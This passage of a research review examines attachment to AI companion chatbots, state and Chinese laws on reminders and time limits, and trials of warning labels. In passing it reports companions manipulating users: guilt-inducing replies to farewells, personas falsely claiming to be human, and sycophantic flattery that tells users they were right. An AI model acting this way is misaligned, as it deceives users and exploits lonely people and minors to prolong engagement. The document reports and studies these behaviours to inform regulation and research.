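Averages can hide opposite trends among individuals, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each participant. They measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was, and wanting by sadness at the end of each week. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge's theory associates with dependence.

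The 23% figure covers all five versions of the chatbot and classifies people by the direction of their trends, not the size, so it doesn't show that 23% became dependent. The difference between groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that about 25% of people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot would show this pattern, compared with 21% of those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one, or one additional person for every 23. The estimate rises to one additional person for every 11 when people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, as they usually would with a companion, are compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

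At the end, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers, and they could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so politeness probably doesn't explain all of the goodbyes. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

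#### No gain in well-being

People felt a little better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, the chatbot had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. The confidence interval for emotional health runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out even a fairly small average benefit or harm over that period. Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the trial with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

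#### What participants believed

At the end, most participants still thought that AI is not truly conscious, and on average they saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. Attachment grew anyway, so a belief that most people would call correct was not enough to prevent it. These majorities and averages don't show whether the firmest skeptics became less attached than others.

After a month, people with relationship-seeking chatbots also rated AI about 5 points higher on a scale of whether it is really conscious, and 11 points higher on how conscious it seems. A single conversation did not measurably change beliefs about whether AI is really conscious. Unlike a cigarette, a companion sends daily messages that can gradually undermine what a user knew when she downloaded it.

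#### What the trial can't settle

Kirk and colleagues assigned the conversations and paid participants £12 an hour to have them, with bonuses for completing each week. They therefore couldn't observe whether participants would struggle to resist opening the app or choose to use it for hours. Some of the sadness in the last week may have been about the end of a pleasant paid routine, since 93% said they had enjoyed the study. The trial also didn't test whether knowledge protects people. That would require telling a random half of participants about the risk of attachment, or how the chatbot's warmth had been engineered, and measuring whether they became less attached than the others.

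*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer, because participants were told before the conversation whether they would be talking to a human or an AI. The researchers asked people which they would rather share an emotional experience with, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, but talking to it made them more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations also shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

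Some of this may be sensible learning, since a person who expected a useless reply and got a kind one has good reason to try again. But people who knew that the sympathy came from a machine still wanted more of it.

### People who already say they are addicted

Other users need no warning, because they already describe their use as out of control. Shen and colleagues analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who reported addictive use of chatbots. Specific symptoms appeared in 197 of them, most often that the chatbot dominated the user's thoughts. In 45 of the 197, people described relapsing or failing to cut down. One person redownloaded the app every time they deleted it. Another had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account without managing to quit, and a third said the hardest part was knowing it wasn't real but being too used to it to stop.

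Teenagers tell similar stories. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2026), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. In 60 posts, teenagers were frustrated with their own use, and in 15 they described quitting and going back. Some uninstalled the app in a moment of clarity and reinstalled it when they felt low. These teenagers understood their use and intended to stop, but failed to follow through when the urge came.

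Awareness did help some of them. The most common reason they gave for wanting to cut down, mentioned in 40 posts, was realizing what they had lost because of the app. One user had quit a week earlier after noticing that they had spent a whole summer talking to AI. But a week is too short to count as quitting for good, and a post can't show what happened next.

Other teenagers stopped without making this kind of resolution. In 18 posts they described using the app less once they had new friends, a partner or other things to do, and in 17 they described losing interest after Character.AI added stricter filters. Either change makes the product less attractive compared with the rest of a person's life, while knowing about its dangers does not.

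In Shen and colleagues' sample, 13 people found that simply trying to break the habit helped, and 15 did not. Substitute activities seemed to work better. Among people hooked on role-playing stories with chatbots, 18 of 19 accounts of writing, drawing, gaming or other hobbies were positive. All four people with a companion-style attachment who tried spending more time with others found that it helped. These numbers are small, and people whose new hobby worked may be more eager to recommend it, but they suggest that the remedy depends on what the chatbot provides. Role-play was the most common type of addictive use in the sample, with 125 cases against 86 involving a companion, and someone absorbed in writing a story already knows that its characters are fictional.

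These figures can't show how common addiction is, because both teams searched for words such as "addiction" and so found people who already thought of their use that way. Someone who deletes a companion and forgets about it has no reason to post. The two samples' relapse figures also can't be compared, since the 45 cases come from accounts that mentioned symptoms, while the 15 come from all the teenagers' posts.

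### Users who benefit and users who stop

A broader search of forums about companions turns up many satisfied users as well as regretful ones. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, examined 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions. They counted 11,245 reported benefits and 10,852 reported harms. A pleasant chat and a lost friendship each count once, so the similar totals don't show that the benefits and harms cancel out.

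Some users give good reasons for staying. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, said his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. In earlier research, De Freitas and other colleagues found that companions can relieve loneliness by making people feel heard.

Many people also stop using chatbots. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. All of them had already used the app for over a month when first surveyed.

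People who used chatbots less intensively at the start were more likely to stop. Using them mainly for companionship made no clear difference. The share who stopped may be lower than a quarter, because heavier users were less likely to answer the second survey. The number who stopped also doesn't show how hard they found it, though many presumably lost interest gradually.

Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described a companion-like relationship rose from 173 in the first survey to 217 in the second. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who remained more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The association was weak, and they measured time with others only in the second survey, so loneliness could have led people to chatbots just as easily as chatbot use could have made them lonely.

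### Whether to call it addiction

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as addiction. Critics cited by Shen and colleagues see too little evidence that chatbot use damages people's lives or stops them functioning. Shen and colleagues reply that the accounts they collected match a standard list of the components of addiction, including preoccupation, withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life and relapse. They also point out that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases already includes gaming disorder.

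The accounts are good evidence that some people are struggling, but weaker evidence of a new disorder. The researchers looked for people who called themselves addicted, so some resemblance to addiction was to be expected in their descriptions. Several components of addiction also fit ordinary love. Someone in love may think about her partner all day, feel better in his company and be miserable when he is away. The sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured could be the start of a dependence or what people normally feel when something they liked is ending.

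Namvarpour and colleagues prefer the term "overreliance", and caution that frequent use is a problem only if it causes distress or interferes with a person's life. Kirk and colleagues report two differences from drugs. The highest level of warmth put people off instead of drawing them in further, and four weeks of use did not measurably harm average well-being. They think "displacement" may be a better description for most people, meaning that time with a chatbot replaces something more worthwhile, but they accept that vulnerable users can be seriously harmed.

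In judging whether awareness protects people, a diagnosis of addiction matters less than whether they can cut back on using a companion when they want to. The teenager who keeps reinstalling an app he wants to be rid of can't, whatever his condition is called. The 108 people who left may never have needed to try. Calling his use an addiction could still affect how he sees his chances of stopping, as Instagram users felt less in control after thinking of their own use that way.

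## Reminders, warnings and time limits for AI companions

The first American state laws on AI companions required companies to tell users that a companion is not human, which most users already know. Newer laws limit how long minors can use a companion and what it can say to them. A time limit can work even on someone who never reads a warning, whereas a reminder protects people only if being aware protects them.

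### What the reminder laws require

New York's rule covers users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to show a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human. An earlier New York State Senate bill would have added that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion", and some accounts of the law still quote that phrase.

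California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), requires companies to tell adults that a companion is not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Frei and Sparzynski point out in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025) that laws with this kind of exception may not cover people who create their own companions, since these users can hardly mistake their companions for humans. If a company knows that a user is a minor, the California law requires it to remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

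According to a California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, an earlier version of the bill would have required repeated reminders for every user and barred companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law kept the reminders only for minors and dropped the restrictions on design.

Three hours is long enough that a teenager who talks to a companion from 9:00 to 11:45 every night would never see California's reminder. Neither provision specifies how long a break must be to restart the three-hour count, so someone who stops for dinner might not see a reminder either.

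By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. All twelve require companies to disclose that the companion is AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. All but New York and Rhode Island added protections for minors, such as measures against emotional manipulation. Washington's law requires companies to keep their chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

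In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft regulations that combined reminders with a design rule. The draft called for a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use, and for reminders that the service is AI when users show signs of dependence. It would also have required companies to let users leave an emotional companion as soon as they asked, which would presumably have ruled out the guilt-inducing replies to farewells that De Freitas and his coauthors recorded.

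### Laws that change the product

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died in 2025. According to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026), the law removes the three-hour reminder for minors and sets new duties from July 1, 2027. By default, minors will be able to use a company's companions for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The app won't send push notifications, and the companion won't draw on earlier conversations, though this last rule is looser for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings.

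Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a minor that it has emotions, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, or asking for money to keep the relationship going. They must still provide usage reminders and periodic notices that the companion is AI, but the law no longer sets the frequency.

The part of SB 1119 that removes the old reminder has no start date of its own. California laws usually take effect on the following January 1, so the reminder for minors may disappear six months before the time limits begin.

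New York's second law, S9051-B, restricts features instead of time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) will bar twelve kinds of features for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to minors that it is human or feels human emotions, claim a personal relationship with them, flatter them, or use personal information they gave it more than twelve hours earlier. The law covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, with exceptions for uses such as customer service, and leaves the existing reminder in place.

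Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. For example, the law bars unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a fourteen-year-old mentions that her dog has died, a company may be unsure whether its chatbot is allowed to ask how she is feeling.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) advises against both warning labels and legal time limits, and prefers controls that parents can set. SB 1119 partly fits that advice because parents can adjust or remove its limits, but the limits also apply to children whose parents do nothing. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, only 5% of participants were using a limit-setting tool before the researchers offered them one, so a default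 limit probably reaches many more people than an optional control.

Some companies acted before the law required them to. By March 2026, Character.AI was limiting under-18s to two hours a day and ending open-ended chats for them, according to Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026).

### A trial of warnings on a flattering chatbot

No published trial appears to have measured how much people used an AI companion after seeing a warning, a reminder, or a disclosure that the company had designed it to keep them talking. In the closest study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behavior as justified. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter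 users "sycophancy".

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three banners above the chat or no banner. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the difference each banner made, in standard deviations.

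| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No clear difference | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No clear difference | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (not clear) | −0.08 (not clear) | −0.09 (not clear) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (not clear) | +0.06 (not clear) | −0.01 (not clear) |

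The first banner conveys almost exactly what New York requires, and it had no detectable effect on any outcome. The more explicit warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would return. The drop was 0.15 standard deviations, which means that about 56% of those who saw the warning were less inclined to return than the average person who saw none, compared with the 50% expected if the warning had no effect.

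Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a chatbot without reducing its influence on them, but the evidence for that contrast is weaker than their title suggests. The explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, nearly as much as the statistically significant drop of 0.11 in their trust in the chatbot's competence. The warnings may therefore have modestly reduced the chatbot's influence. The conclusion is better supported for willingness to make amends, which barely changed.

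The trial also provides little evidence about how warnings would affect someone attached to a companion. Participants had one short conversation with a chatbot they had never used before, then answered a question about whether they would use it again. They had much less to give up than someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

### The argument that reminders may do harm

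Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people get attached to companions they know are not human, and confide in them partly because they are not human. They also argue that a reminder may distress someone who has nobody else to talk to.

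#### Users already know

There is good evidence for the first claim, including Kirk and colleagues' trial and the interviews with people who loved companions they knew to be artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Knowing that a companion was artificial did not keep the posters from feeling guilt, obligation or grief. However, the researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so teenagers protected by this knowledge were unlikely to appear.

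Even so, a reminder could help people keep in mind what they already know, because a companion's messages can gradually change how they see it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants asked her companion whether she would die alone with her cats, and its reassurance made it seem more like a person than a tool. Pictures on cigarette packs prompted attempts to quit without changing what smokers believed about the risk, and a reminder might likewise work without telling users anything new.

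Some companions also contradict the notice. In November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked several chatbots whether they were human. One Character.AI persona answered "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human" (Phillips, *The Ticker Tape*). The Wilde persona is unlikely to fool an adult, but it might fool a young child. Correcting such false claims is probably the best reason for a reminder, although there would be fewer to correct under a rule like Washington's, which stops companions from making them.

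#### People confide because it isn't human

Campos-Castillo explains that people confide in chatbots because they don't expect a chatbot to judge, tease or gossip, and that confiding tends to strengthen attachment. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), students who used ChatGPT described it as a low-risk place to share their feelings. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of research on chatbots and mental health, reports that making a counseling chatbot more human-like sometimes leads people to disclose less.

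These findings make it plausible that people tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a person, but they don't show that reminders would make users confide more. If users already know that a companion isn't human, another notice gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. The notice could still bring the fact to mind, but that might just as easily make the companion less comforting. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that people felt less heard when a message carried an AI label. The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not measurably change whether people felt understood, and they didn't measure how much people confided.

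If reminders did lead people to confide more, they could be harmful. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who disclosed a lot about themselves. But this may be because unhappy people have more to confide.

#### A reminder may hurt

The third claim has the least evidence and involves the most serious possible harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite research in which people drew comfort from a companion but were also sad that it wasn't human. They worry that, in extreme cases, a reminder could prompt suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the companion in its world. They note that one young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. A single case can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, but it is a good reason to test reminders carefully.

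*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user who told the companion Replika about a spouse's infidelity. Replika responded by asking for the user's name, and the user angrily demanded that it "pretend [to be] human for once". The user was upset by a clumsy reply, not a legal notice, but a notice at that moment would probably have been no more welcome.

Researchers disagree about when reminders should appear. Laestadius thinks apps may need to pause them when a user is vulnerable. This gives priority to the user's immediate distress. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that lawmakers consider showing reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations, which is where attachment is most likely to grow. A three-hour timer accounts for neither distress nor attachment. New York's notice at the start of an interaction is less likely to interrupt a painful conversation, though some people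 open the app because they are already upset.

None of these objections applies to a message that only suggests taking a break. California's reminder for minors suggests a break and also states that the companion isn't human, while New York requires only the statement. A state worried about distress could keep the suggestion and drop the repeated statement. Interviewed in *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo asks for research on the wording and timing of reminders and doesn't argue for removing them all.

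### What carries over from older products

Evidence on cigarettes, gambling and social media can suggest where warnings about AI companions are most likely to fail. But companions differ from those products in several ways, some of which make warnings less likely to work and others more likely.

#### Receiving and believing the message

Nearly everyone already believes that AI companions aren't human and that cigarettes are addictive, so few people learn anything from a notice or label saying so. Users may know less about why a companion is so warm, or how a company profits when they keep using it. The truth campaign against smoking suggests that showing teenagers how a company manipulates them can discourage some from starting.

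Unlike a smoker, a user of an AI companion can ask the product whether its warning is true. The companion might undermine the warning by reassuring her that what they have is different. When another of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how precious such an experience was to her. It could respond to a health warning in the same sympathetic way. But a company could also train its companion to confirm the warning and explain it.

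#### Applying it to oneself

Some people who rely on a chatbot for company don't think of it as a companion. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 46.8% of users who said they mainly used a chatbot for something else still described their relationship with it in terms of companionship. These users could easily assume that a warning about AI companions doesn't apply to them.

Warnings could adapt to each user, as companions already do. An app could show a user that she had spent 14 hours talking to her companion that week, mostly after midnight, and include a question about whether she wanted to. Gambling messages that prompted players to assess their own gambling seemed to work better than general information. Still, personal figures may help people recognize a problem without helping them stop, as with the hourly reality checks in Denmark.

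#### Deciding to change

Unlike a smoker who quits, an isolated person who gives up an AI companion may be left with nobody to talk to. She could accept everything in the warning and still reasonably decide to keep using the companion. If it has gradually replaced her friends, leaving will also have become harder. A warning may therefore need to come with some way of finding other company. Several of the teenagers in the Reddit studies used companions less after they made new friends.

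Many people have not started using AI companions, and they have less to lose. Evidence also suggests that trying a companion usually doesn't lead to a lasting habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either talk to a companion or play word games every day. The study had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. In a survey four weeks after it ended, 62% of respondents in the word-game group said they had kept playing for at least a while, compared with 22% of respondents in the companion group who said the same about the companion. Of the 65 respondents in the companion group, 6 were still using it.

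These participants had not sought out a companion, so the result may not apply to lonely people who do. But it suggests that a warning would usually have less to overcome with new companion users than with people who already smoke.

#### Stopping when the urge comes

Giving up an AI companion doesn't cause chemical withdrawal, so it should be easier than giving up nicotine or opioids, but it may still be painful. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who felt closer to their companions also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The researchers recruited these users through social media groups for companion chatbots, where the most attached users are probably overrepresented.

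A pause or a time limit seems more promising than another reminder. Short delays cut social media use by about a third among Danish teenagers, and they might help people who open an AI companion out of habit. They would do less for someone who opens it once and talks for three hours. SB 1119's one-hour limit would interrupt that user if they were a minor whose parents had left the limit on.

Companions could also help people stop, which older products could not. When a user says goodnight, a companion could say goodnight without prolonging the conversation, or it could suggest sleep at a time the user had chosen earlier. But the suggestion might increase use. TikTok's break prompts seemed to make trusting users like the app more and use it more, and a companion that tenderly told someone to get some rest could become even harder to leave. A company would have to check total use as well as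 whether people ended the conversation after the suggestion.

#### How the company responds

A company can show a legally required reminder while making its companion more affectionate. Kirk and colleagues changed their chatbot's warmth by adjusting a single number, which is much easier than redesigning a cigarette. Laws that require only reminders allow this, but New York's new restrictions on simulated emotion and flattery limit it, at least for minors.

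Restrictions on one company's product can also send users to its competitors. SB 1119's two-hour limit covers all of a company's companions combined, but a teenager who reaches it can open another company's app. The law would then reduce his total time with companions by less than it reduced his time on the first app. Switching takes a minute, but he would have to leave behind a character he has a history with, which may discourage some of the most attached users.

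### A trial to separate the message, the pause and the product

Real products often change in several ways at once, so a fall in use after a new law wouldn't show which change caused it. A trial could vary three parts of a companion separately.

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Message | None; a reminder that it isn't human; an explanation of how the app keeps people talking |
| Pause | None; a blank screen for 30 seconds after every 20 minutes of conversation |
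| Companion | The usual version; one that accepts goodbyes, sends no unprompted messages and doesn't claim to have feelings |

The message would appear in a banner that didn't interrupt the chat, and the pause screen would have no text. Researchers could then tell whether people stopped because of what they had read or because they had to wait. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists earlier designs that the pause could draw on, including a screen that asks people after 20 minutes whether they want to continue and a 30-second delay before an AI's suggestion appears.

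Combining every version of each part gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed on each side of a comparison, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, is

n = 16 ÷ d²

For a difference of 0.1, slightly smaller than the effects of Ibrahim and colleagues' explicit warnings on people's ratings, this gives 1,600 people. A study with 400 people in each group, or 4,800 in total, would show each version of the message to 1,600 people and give each version of the pause and of the companion to 2,400. Testing whether a message works better when it comes with a pause would take about four times as many people.

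The main outcome should be the total time people spend with all chatbots on all their devices, measured after one month and after six months. Measuring only time spent with the companion in the trial would miss people who switched to another chatbot. The researchers should also record how often people delete a companion and come back to it, how much time they spend with other people, and how lonely they are. Asking about mood shortly after each reminder would test whether reminders make people feel worse. The researchers should begin with adults who are not at risk of suicide, and stop any message that seems to cause serious distress.

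Researchers should sample existing users of companions separately from people who have never had one, and make each sample large enough to analyze alone. They would offer the people who have never had one a free companion without paying them to use it, so that, unlike Kirk and colleagues, they could see who started using it and who continued.

Such a trial would be cheap because companies hold the records it needs, and the Danish authority persuaded two gambling operators to take part in a similar one. If no company volunteers, researchers could use the nine state laws that take effect in 2027 as a rougher test. They could compare phone logs from people in those states with logs from people elsewhere, before and after each law begins, but they would learn little if companies made the same changes nationwide at the same time.
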